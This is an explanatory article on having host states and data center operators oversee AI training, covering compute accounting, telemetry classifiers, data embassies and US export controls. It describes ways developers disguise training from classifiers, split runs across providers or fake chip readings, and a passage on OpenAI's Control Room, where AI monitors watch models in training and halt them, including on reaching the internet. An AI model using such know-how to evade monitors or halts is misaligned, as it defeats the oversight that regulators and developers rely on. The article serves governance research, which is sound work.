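# Delegating AI oversight duties to host states and data center operators

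## Who is the host of an AI system, and why let it enforce the rules?

Delegated oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means leaving the checking or enforcing of AI rules to whoever hosts the computers, instead of to the authority that made the rules. Developers train and run the most advanced AI models in data centers, buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. The host state is the state where a data center stands, and the operator is the company that runs it or rents out its computing power ("compute"). Both have access to the machines that a distant government lacks. As precedents outside AI, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, cite airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks, which must keep records and block illicit money.

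In a hypothetical case, a Canadian developer wants to train a large model to sell in Britain. It rents chips that an American operator runs in a building near Riyadh, which makes Saudi Arabia the host state. Suppose that British law requires anyone who trains a model above a certain size for the British market to report it and submit it for safety tests. The rule binds the developer, and the British authority is the regulator. The regulator has no inspectors in Riyadh and no right to send any. If it suspects that the developer is training an unreported model, it can rely on what the developer tells it, or it can ask the operator or the Saudi government to look.

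How much the operator could report depends on what the developer rents. In this example, the developer rents cloud computing, which means the operator owns the chips and sells the use of them. The operator therefore knows at least how many chips the customer has and for how long. Developers often choose this because building a data center costs so much up front. If the Canadian company had bought its own chips and rented only floor space, power and cooling for them (called colocation), the operator would control access to the building but know rather little about the work going on inside. A developer with enough money can also build and run its own data center, making it the operator too.

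That last arrangement is a serious complication, because the most advanced AI work takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, and some AI companies run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies compute to itself, so that it cannot avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. This formally closes the loophole, but the company would still be reporting on itself, and only the host state would be outside the developer's control.

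Where the operator and developer are separate companies, the most basic duty a regulator can place on the operator is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice from banking. Before serving a customer, the operator establishes who the customer is and who owns it. In the Riyadh case, the operator would ask for the Canadian company's registration papers, trace its owners and see whether any of them appears on a list of banned buyers. Without the check, a banned company could set up a shell company in a third country and rent the chips through it. KYC does not reveal what the customer does with the chips.

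### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Political scientists have a general model for arrangements like this one. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual two-party model of regulation, which has only a rule-maker and a rule-taker. An intermediary is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behavior. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists private auditors to monitor imports and other independent bodies to accredit the auditors. States can also be intermediaries, as when one government presses others to comply with a UN Security Council mandate.

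In the Riyadh case, Britain is the regulator, the Canadian developer is the target, and Saudi Arabia and the data center operator are possible intermediaries. They may form a chain in which Britain asks Saudi Arabia, Saudi Arabia instructs the operator, and the operator checks the developer. Information has to travel back along the same chain, and Abbott and colleagues warn that an intermediary can add to it or alter it in its own interest. They also observe that an intermediary applying a vague rule ends up making part of the rule. If the British law did not define when two training runs count as one, for example, somebody at the operator would have to decide. Heim and colleagues applied this model to AI, proposing that operators secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut them off.

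Economists have studied a narrower version of this relationship as the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the regulator) gives a task to an agent (the operator or host state). The agent knows more than the principal about what is going on and has different aims, so it can neglect the task without the principal noticing. Either condition alone would be manageable, because an agent with the same aims could use its knowledge on the principal's behalf, and a principal who saw everything could correct an agent with different aims.

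Suppose the operator earns $20 million in profit on the Canadian contract and would lose all of it by reporting the developer. If it keeps quiet and the regulator finds out, it pays a $100 million fine. An operator that cares only about money will report when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, *F* the fine and *G* the profit from silence. Here *p* must exceed one in five. The regulator can raise *F* by law, up to a point. Raising *p* is harder, because it depends on the regulator's own ability to find things out, and the regulator delegated oversight because it lacked that ability. A real operator may be more honest than this because it cares about its reputation. The regulator cannot fine a host state, so its government has to look for something it can withhold, such as chips or investment.

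Abbott and colleagues point out, though, that the principal-agent model focuses on relations between principal and agent and assumes that the agent can manage the target. A Saudi inspectorate could be entirely loyal to the British rule and still fail if nobody on its staff could tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

### Why delegate at all?

The main reason to let the host enforce the rules is that it is already where the system runs. Saudi police can enter the building tomorrow, while British inspectors would need Saudi consent. Abbott and colleagues list access to the target among the capacities for which regulators turn to intermediaries, along with expertise, independence and legitimacy. The operator already collects billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware for its own purposes. It can also stop the work directly by suspending an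 account, whereas a British authority may take years to collect a penalty from a company in Canada, and the chips keep running in the meantime.

Delegation also lowers costs, because a regulator that uses records the operator already keeps needs fewer inspectors. It may also ease concerns about sovereignty, since a government that would never admit foreign officials to a strategic site may be willing to have its own officials do the same checks. Companies may accept those officials more readily, too.

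The host state may already be obliged to do some of this work. International law expects states, in some circumstances, to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not harm other states, which is known as due diligence. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled influence and cyber operations, proposes that states meet this duty, where it applies, by requiring companies that supply compute to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and restrict access in particular cases. The duty stays with the state, and what it requires depends on the severity of the harm, the knowledge of the risk and the provider's degree of control. Britain could not use this argument to make Saudi Arabia enforce every British rule on AI, but it might use it to seek action over a model that someone was about to turn against British infrastructure.

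These advantages come with two dangers. One is incapacity, when the host lacks the staff, skill or legal power to do the job. The other is capture, when the enforcer comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to oversee. Researchers have looked for capture in many other kinds of local enforcement. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two dangers apart. For example, accredited private auditors had recently certified a factory in Karachi when it caught fire in 2012, and such a certificate looks the same whether the auditor missed the hazards or chose to overlook them.

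Payment is one route to capture. Abbott and colleagues note that an intermediary may become too responsive to a target that pays it, especially when the target can go "intermediary shopping" among competitors. An operator is arguably in a worse position than an auditor, because enforcement would require it to cut off the service it sells, whereas an auditor is paid to inspect. A follow-up article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, *Enriching the RIT framework*, stresses the importance of how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. This is awkward for compute, because the developer chose the operator and the operator chose Riyadh, so the British regulator selected neither.

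Host states face a similar temptation to enforce rules loosely, since they compete for data centers. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight. A host that strictly enforces a foreign rule may lose investment to a neighbor that does not.

### Several states, one building

The regulator's choice of delegate also depends on who has legal authority over the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two principles that matter most. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad.

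Saudi Arabia can claim authority over the data center near Riyadh because it stands on Saudi soil. The United States can do so because the operator is American. Canada can claim authority over the developer, and Britain can argue that the model will have substantial effects there. If the machines store personal data from, say, India, the Indian government may add its own claim. None of these claims excludes the others.

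A claim also does not guarantee control. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of chips depends on its enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and existing international agreements. An American order would reach the Riyadh machines through the operator's headquarters, where managers can instruct staff and systems abroad. A Saudi order would reach them directly, at the site. If the orders conflict, the operator cannot obey both, and Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts by negotiation.

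Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer official requests for data wherever it is stored. Other governments dislike this, and some have tried to put their data out of reach. Al Bayan's *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن.. حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report from 1 December, describes an American diplomatic effort to counter that trend. Overlapping jurisdiction can help a regulator looking for a delegate, since Britain, for example, can try Washington if Riyadh will not help.

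### Who runs the data centers outside the United States?

How often the US government would be the right one to turn to is partly an empirical question, and Richardson and colleagues tried to answer it. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched for data center projects in 193 countries. For each one, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects" or partnerships with large companies to build one. Where this turned up nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They manually reviewed every entry and recorded 26 variables for each project. They found 775 projects, built or planned, in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

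Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers used the amount invested as a rough proxy for compute. This makes American companies' share much larger than a count of projects would, because they run relatively few but very expensive projects.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
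| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (neither US nor Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

In 26 countries, all the money that the researchers could link to US or Chinese operators belonged to US operators, and in eight it all belonged to Chinese operators. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, had a mix of both.

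Richardson and colleagues used the 48% figure to estimate how much of the world's compute is within reach of American law, either by territory or through an operator. The Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that 54% of world capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives a total of about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

The largest problem with that number is in the bottom row of the table. Nobody knows who operates or will operate more than half of the projects, which account for over a third of the money. If all of these operators turned out to be American, the US share of investment would be 84% outside the country and about 93% worldwide. The researchers suspect that 48% is too low for data centers already in use, because many of the projects with unknown operators are still planned and have yet to name one. They also say that 76% could be too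 high, because China discloses little about its data centers, which are less likely to have American operators. Synergy's 54% comes from a count of hyperscale (very large) data centers and may not hold for compute in general.

The search method may also have tilted the sample toward American companies, because it asked about partnerships with large companies, many of which are American. About 12% of the projects had met delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, so some of the money counted may never be spent on chips. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the wave of AI agreements that accompanied the 2025 Saudi-US summit.

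The 48% figure has another limit, which matters more for delegation than for the researchers' own question. Their definition of an operator covers both a cloud company that owns the chips and a company that merely runs the building. Their list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space for customers' own machines, alongside Amazon and Microsoft. The 48% therefore measures where American law might provide some leverage, but not how much the company there could see or whether it would cooperate. Even so, investment is concentrated enough in the hands of American operators that the finding would hold despite considerable error. That concentration gives the United States a choice between host states and operators that few other regulators have.

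### Hosts that give up some of their power

Some states have begun to sign away part of their authority over the buildings on their soil in order to attract foreign data. The discussion so far has assumed that the host state has full authority over them.

Luxembourg was the first to do so. In June 2017 it agreed to host a "data embassy" for Estonia, a room of servers holding copies of the data the Estonian state needs to keep running if an attack destroys the originals. Under Article 3 of the treaty, which *Luxembourg Info Agreement (2022)* reproduces, the premises are inviolable and exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution. No Luxembourg official, including police and military, may enter the premises or look at the data without Estonia's approval, as Euronews (2019) explained. Estonia wanted a special treaty because nobody knew whether the Vienna Convention, which gives ordinary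 embassies their immunity, would protect servers. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017), Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in unstable regions to have formal agreements of this kind by 2029. A Gartner analyst quoted in Allan (2026), *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*, distinguishes these arrangements from an ordinary backup abroad, which remains subject to the host's courts and warrants.

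These embassies hold government records, and nobody is likely to train a dangerous model in one, but someone might in a commercial version. Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes a 2018 Bahraini law that places foreign cloud customers' data in Bahraini data centers under the law of the customer's home state. Saudi Arabia has proposed to go further. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, with the stated aim of attracting investment in data centers and AI. The draft has not become law, and the law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, lists it as not yet in force. It would determine whose law governs the data and software inside a data center, but despite its name it contains no rules for AI systems.

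Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes the three types of hub in the draft. A private hub would serve a foreign government exclusively and enjoy immunities agreed by the two states, much like Estonia's. In an extended hub, a foreign operator would host customers under foreign law, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the law and with good practice in security and data protection. In a virtual hub, the service provider would designate a foreign country whose courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over customers' content. The provider could choose only a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated.

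The British regulator's position would change if the Canadian developer's chips were in a virtual hub. The operator could designate Canadian law for the developer's data and software, but not British law, because the developer is not a British company. Saudi inspectors, who are best placed to look, would in most circumstances have handed the matter to Canada. An extended hub would instead make the US government answerable for the American operator. In either case, Britain would still be delegating oversight, but to a government that has no police in Riyadh.

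A regulator in the guest country could gain from the same arrangement. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter citing Bloomberg, reported that the Saudi law could give the United States control over computing power in data embassies and so help keep advanced military AI from reaching China through Saudi companies. If Saudi Arabia stepped back, American regulators might have more direct access to the machines when enforcing American rules on American chips.

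Saudi Arabia would still keep some authority over a virtual hub. Its officials could act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might amount to a harmful act against the Kingdom "or any other state", which is broad enough to cover a threat to Britain, but Riyadh would decide whether to use that power. The Saudi cabinet could also end any hub agreement to protect national security. The hub's legal protections would then continue for at least 120 days while customers moved their data elsewhere, which is long enough to complete many training runs. A general clause protects Saudi security and sovereignty from anything else in the draft, and might allow the government to step in sooner.

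## What can a data center operator see, and what can it stop?

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that an operator could play for a regulator. As a securer, it protects the machines and what is on them, for example by preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. As a record keeper, it stores data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace the developer of a model that has caused harm. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims, such as a company's claim that it is training several small models rather than one large one. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off service to a customer that breaks the rules, such as a developer without a required license.

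Operators already do much of the security work and record keeping for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues think operators' defenses can stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Verification is harder, and enforcement depends on it because an operator cannot act on a violation that nobody has noticed. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would let operators keep their records private until a government requests them under existing legal powers, though regulators might require automatic reports of very large training runs.

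### What the operator already holds

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers often keep detailed technical data as well as billing records, and use the technical data to tune their service. The table summarizes the findings.

| Data | Does the operator have it? | What it helps to establish | Could a customer falsify it? |
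|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Compute used, likely type of work | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Compute used, type of work | In part, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators | Compute used, type of work | In part, at a cost in performance |
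| Code, training data, settings | No | What the model is and how the customer trained it | Not applicable |

Chip-hours are the most dependable of these, because a customer cannot use 10,000 chips while the operator bills it for 1,000. Identity is weaker evidence because a customer can invent a director, and it is especially weak when a rich customer wants to stay hidden. For such customers, Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. That would be far too expensive for every cloud customer, but very few rent enough chips to train an advanced model.

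### How much compute did the customer use?

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's chips performed. In the simplest version, the operator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the average share of that speed they achieve, and the time in use.

Suppose that the Canadian developer rents 10,000 chips near Riyadh for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and averages 40% of that:

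10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The operator can take the number of chips and the days from its invoices and the speed from the manufacturer's specifications. Only the 40% is a guess, and an operator that records how busy its chips are can replace it with a measurement. Assuming 100% instead gives 7.8 × 10^25, the most computation the customer could have done on those machines. That maximum is higher for less precise number formats, which chips process faster, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some developers have trained large models with them.

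An account's total compute is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model on it, so it is most useful for clearing customers. If the total is below the legal threshold, no model trained on the account can have exceeded the threshold, and the operator need not look further. A total above the threshold doesn't show that any one model exceeded it, because the customer may have trained several models or none.

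Whether a training run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations counts as large depends on the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force until January 2025, also used 10^26. The Canadian run is three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. With the same chips, the developer would cross the European threshold after 29 days and the American one after 289.

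The assumptions matter if an operator wants to flag customers by chip count. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed, to reach 10^26 operations. By the calculation above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. An operator that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some who reached 10^26 with fewer.

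The American number now has a bigger problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that the company has since June recommended 10^25 for large developers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may still have used more.

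Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover those models again, but about 3,200 of the chips in the example could reach it in 90 days. More operators would then have to check more customers, and some of those operators would be smaller companies with fewer staff. As developers learn to get more from each operation, regulators can also infer less from the count about what a model can do.

### Is the customer training a model or running one?

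The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). Rules often apply only to training, so an operator has to tell the two apart, which is called workload classification.

An operator can tell training from inference because the two differ physically. In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. In training, the chips also make a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw changes in a recognizable way. Large training runs also keep thousands of chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet.

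*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well an operator could exploit this. Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the nine exposes the customer's code or data. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

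Even at that error rate, most of the jobs an operator flags could be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training, the operator would catch all or nearly all of them, but would also flag about 30 of the other 980. Heim and colleagues, writing when the best comparable classifiers reached about 95% accuracy, warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator. They proposed starting with the few customers that have enough chips to matter, asking them to declare what they are doing, and using the classifier to check their declarations. A person would follow up the doubtful cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) develops a check of this kind, comparing declared work with the electric current that a chip draws.

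The classifier's sensitivity is a choice, and the operator and the regulator want different settings. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to miss nothing, and a cloud company to prefer fewer so that legitimate customers aren't bothered. A regulator that delegates the classification therefore needs to set the sensitivity itself, or at least know what it is.

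Customers may also disguise their work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and improved the classifier in response. On disguises it had not seen before, the classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest cases. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their hardest disguise reduced detection of training to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. An extra rule raised it to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might do less well against a new one. Disguising the work also slowed training by 28% to 69% in their tests.

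These are good results for a young field, but they come from small machines. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands. It is encouraging that they caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs spread over several chips, but the error rates could be different in a commercial data center full of unfamiliar software.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it would in ordinary use. They also get better results from finished models by letting them compute for longer. A rule that covers only training would miss part of what makes a system powerful, even if the operator classified every job correctly.

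### What the operator cannot see

A data center operator can't tell from a power meter what a model has learned. If one customer trained a model on novels and another trained an equally large one on viral genomes, the operator's readings might look much the same. Heim and colleagues concluded that the operator would need the customer's code and data to find out which data went into a model, how the developer designed it, or whether anyone ran a particular safety test. The operator normally has no right to look at that code and data except to maintain the machines or obey a legal order.

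In the Riyadh case, the operator can help a good deal with the British duty to report large training runs. It can notice a run of more than 10^25 operations and tell the British authority, which can check its files for a report. For the safety tests, the operator could refuse to continue until the developer produces proof of approval. But it could not judge whether the tests were any good, or whether the developer had tested the same model it later sold.

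Encryption further limits what an operator can see. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep their own encryption keys, so that the cloud company cannot read their stored data. Data normally has to be decrypted while a chip works on it, but confidential computing protects it during that step too. The chip does the work in a sealed area, called a "trusted execution environment", that even the operator's staff cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has one. The operator can still see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity they use, so compute accounting still works.

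The same technology might eventually help a regulator more than it hinders one. The sealed area can produce evidence of what happened inside it, so a developer could prove that it ran a certain test on a certain model, with a certain result, and reveal nothing else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also running compute meters inside such an area. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully proved these techniques in commercial use. An operator could offer them to its customers, but a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to choose them.

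### Arrangements that leave the operator with less

Everything so far assumes an ordinary cloud service, in which the operator manages the chips. Some customers instead rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software. The operator then can't take readings from inside the machines, but it still knows how many it has rented out and controls the network between them.

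In colocation, the customer brings its own chips, and the operator may be able to monitor only the electricity meter. Ten thousand H100s and their servers draw more than 10 megawatts, so the operator will know that it has a large customer, but working out what the customer is doing is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the load behind one meter as the sum of one main training run and many smaller jobs, all of which fluctuate. Detecting the training run then means distinguishing this mixture from the load of a building that runs the same small jobs alongside inference. Tests of classifiers on a single chip, with nothing else on the cable, don't show whether they can do this.

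A developer could also divide its work among several operators so that none of them sees enough to raise an alarm. Banks call this structuring when criminals split one large payment into many small ones. Even if each operator reported accurately on its own machines, no single report would show the total. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends cautiously assuming that seemingly separate cloud customers may all be working for one actor. Somebody would have to combine the operators' records, and the regulator is the obvious candidate because operators are competitors and may break antitrust law by sharing customer details. Records of how fast a customer uses compute would also help, since a very high rate can reveal part of a larger run long before the customer's total looks suspicious.

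Heim and colleagues were not very worried about structuring. They reasoned that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next model's training across more than ten large providers to stay under it at each one. Few developers could find that many, let alone coordinate them in secret. Anthropic's disclosure weakens this argument, at least for a threshold of 10^26, because a developer that can build a frontier model with less compute than that doesn't need to split its training at all.

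### Stopping the work

Operators commonly suspend the accounts of customers who break their terms of service. Heim and colleagues also list milder measures, such as giving a customer fewer chips, pausing a suspicious job, or withholding a large cluster until the customer shows a license. In colocation, the operator has cruder tools and may have to cut the power or the network connection.

In their assessment, an operator in 2024 generally could not block one particular model, because it could not see which model was running. If the Canadian developer ran a dangerous model and a hospital's appointment system from the same account, the operator might have to stop both. The operator could stop only the copies on its own machines, so a developer that had saved the weights elsewhere could start the model again with another provider.

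A developer can be far more precise with its own jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company contains models during research, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system it built to halt them. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the servers find that it no longer has permission and reject the request. The delay occurs because the servers store permissions briefly before checking again, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers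 reject all such requests until it is working again.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while its public services have separate shutdown procedures. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

An independent operator could not simply copy this, because it does not have the developer's list of jobs and cannot read a model's reasoning. The 35 seconds also start only after someone decides to stop the job. In the Riyadh case, a British official would first have to persuade the operator or the Saudi government, which might take days or weeks. A regulator that wants a fast halt has to settle beforehand who may order one and on what evidence.

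### When the operator is the developer

A company that trains models in its own data centers has none of the blind spots described above. It has the code, the data and the test results, and it can stop one job without stopping the others. But delegation works worst in this case, because the operator is also the company being regulated, so there is no intermediary.

A developer that runs its own data center also has less incentive to report violations. An independent operator that reports its customer loses the profit on one contract, $20 million in the earlier example, but a developer that reports itself may lose the model, which could be worth billions. A fine of $100 million would therefore hardly deter the developer from hiding a violation, even if discovery were certain. The developer's evidence is also less reliable, because chip readings pass through software that the owner of the chips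 controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner could invent readings or replay old ones. The high accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari report applies to such a developer only if the hardware prevents this tampering. Otherwise the regulator needs its own instrument in the building.

Some cloud companies are separate from the developers they serve but have close financial ties to them, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. A cloud company that has invested in a customer earns money from the customer's success as well as from the fees it charges. Heim and colleagues expect the temptation to collude in false reports to be unusually strong when the operator and developer are one firm or close partners. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, making operators' licenses depend on honest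 reporting, requiring some independence between the two businesses and, for developers with their own data centers, possibly direct inspection. Inspection may well be necessary, but the regulator would then be doing work it had hoped to delegate.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Customers have good reasons not to want a data center operator to monitor them. Training methods are trade secrets, and a government may later demand anything the operator records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

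Lu examines two further objections from American law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company may usually look at its own records, but if it monitors customers only because the government told it to, a court might treat it as the government's agent. Customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to privacy. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what the government can force people to say. Lu regards computer code as expression, so an order to write a decryption tool would probably be compelled speech.

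However, Lu finds little wrong with requiring operators to report objective figures, such as the processing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. Under the third-party doctrine, people have less claim to privacy in information they have given to someone else, and chip-hours fit that description much better than encrypted files do. Requiring operators to report their own judgments is more problematic. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal didn't specify how to determine whether a model could do so, and a company might have had to look at the customer's data to find out.

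The constitutional line is therefore close to the technical one. Compute accounting uses data that operators already collect for their own billing. Workload classification is less clear-cut. A classifier's finding that a job is "98% likely to be training" is partly a judgment, and an operator that ran the classifier only to satisfy a regulator would look more like a government agent than one that used it to manage its machines. These constitutional limits apply to the US government, so a British or Saudi order would raise other questions.

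In response to general privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues argue that the scheme would affect only a small number of large companies, whereas laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Operators could also keep their data to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. To reassure allies, the United States could let American operators report to the government of the customer's home country, in return for some exchange of information. The operator in Riyadh would then report the Canadian developer to the Canadian government, and Britain would depend on Canada to pass the report on.

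## What duties does the law already place on operators?

Most duties that bind data center operators today come from American export controls, which determine who may have advanced chips but barely regulate how anyone uses them. Since November 19, 2026, operators outside the United States have needed an American license to rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued that rule after similar ideas had mostly failed for three years.

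### Proposals that never took effect

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early and detailed case for such duties in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, keep records on them and report any who seemed high-risk. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the checks didn't apply to ordinary customers. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't easily recall a chip once it has been sold.

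The Commerce Department took up part of this idea in January 2024. Its proposed rule would have made American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal also included the reporting duty that Lu found problematic, which covered large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department did not finalize the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the reporting duty rested. The revocation did not affect the identification duty, which rests on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term.

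California's legislature passed its own version in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. It covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations each. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down everything the customer was running. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it focused on the size of models and not on where people deployed them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, places safety duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

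### Easier access to chips for approved operators

In the fall of 2024, BIS offered operators an easier way to get advanced chips. Sellers needed a license to export these chips to data centers in many countries, but under the Data Center Validated End User program, an operator could apply for approval to receive certain chips without those licenses, according to a summary on JD Supra. In return, the operator had to give American officials information about its security and customers, and accept visits from them. If BIS withdrew its approval, the operator would have to wait for licenses again, which could cost it more than a fine if its competitors were expanding quickly.

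The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded the program in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. *New BIS License Types*, a notice to exporters, describes a new "universal" status that let operators that owned their chips build data centers under a single authorization anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau required operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Operators from a group of allied countries could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside that group.

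Under these conditions, BIS would have learned a good deal about where chips were but much less about what customers were doing. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, but that restriction applied to the exporter, and an operator would not normally export weights.

None of this was tested in practice. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

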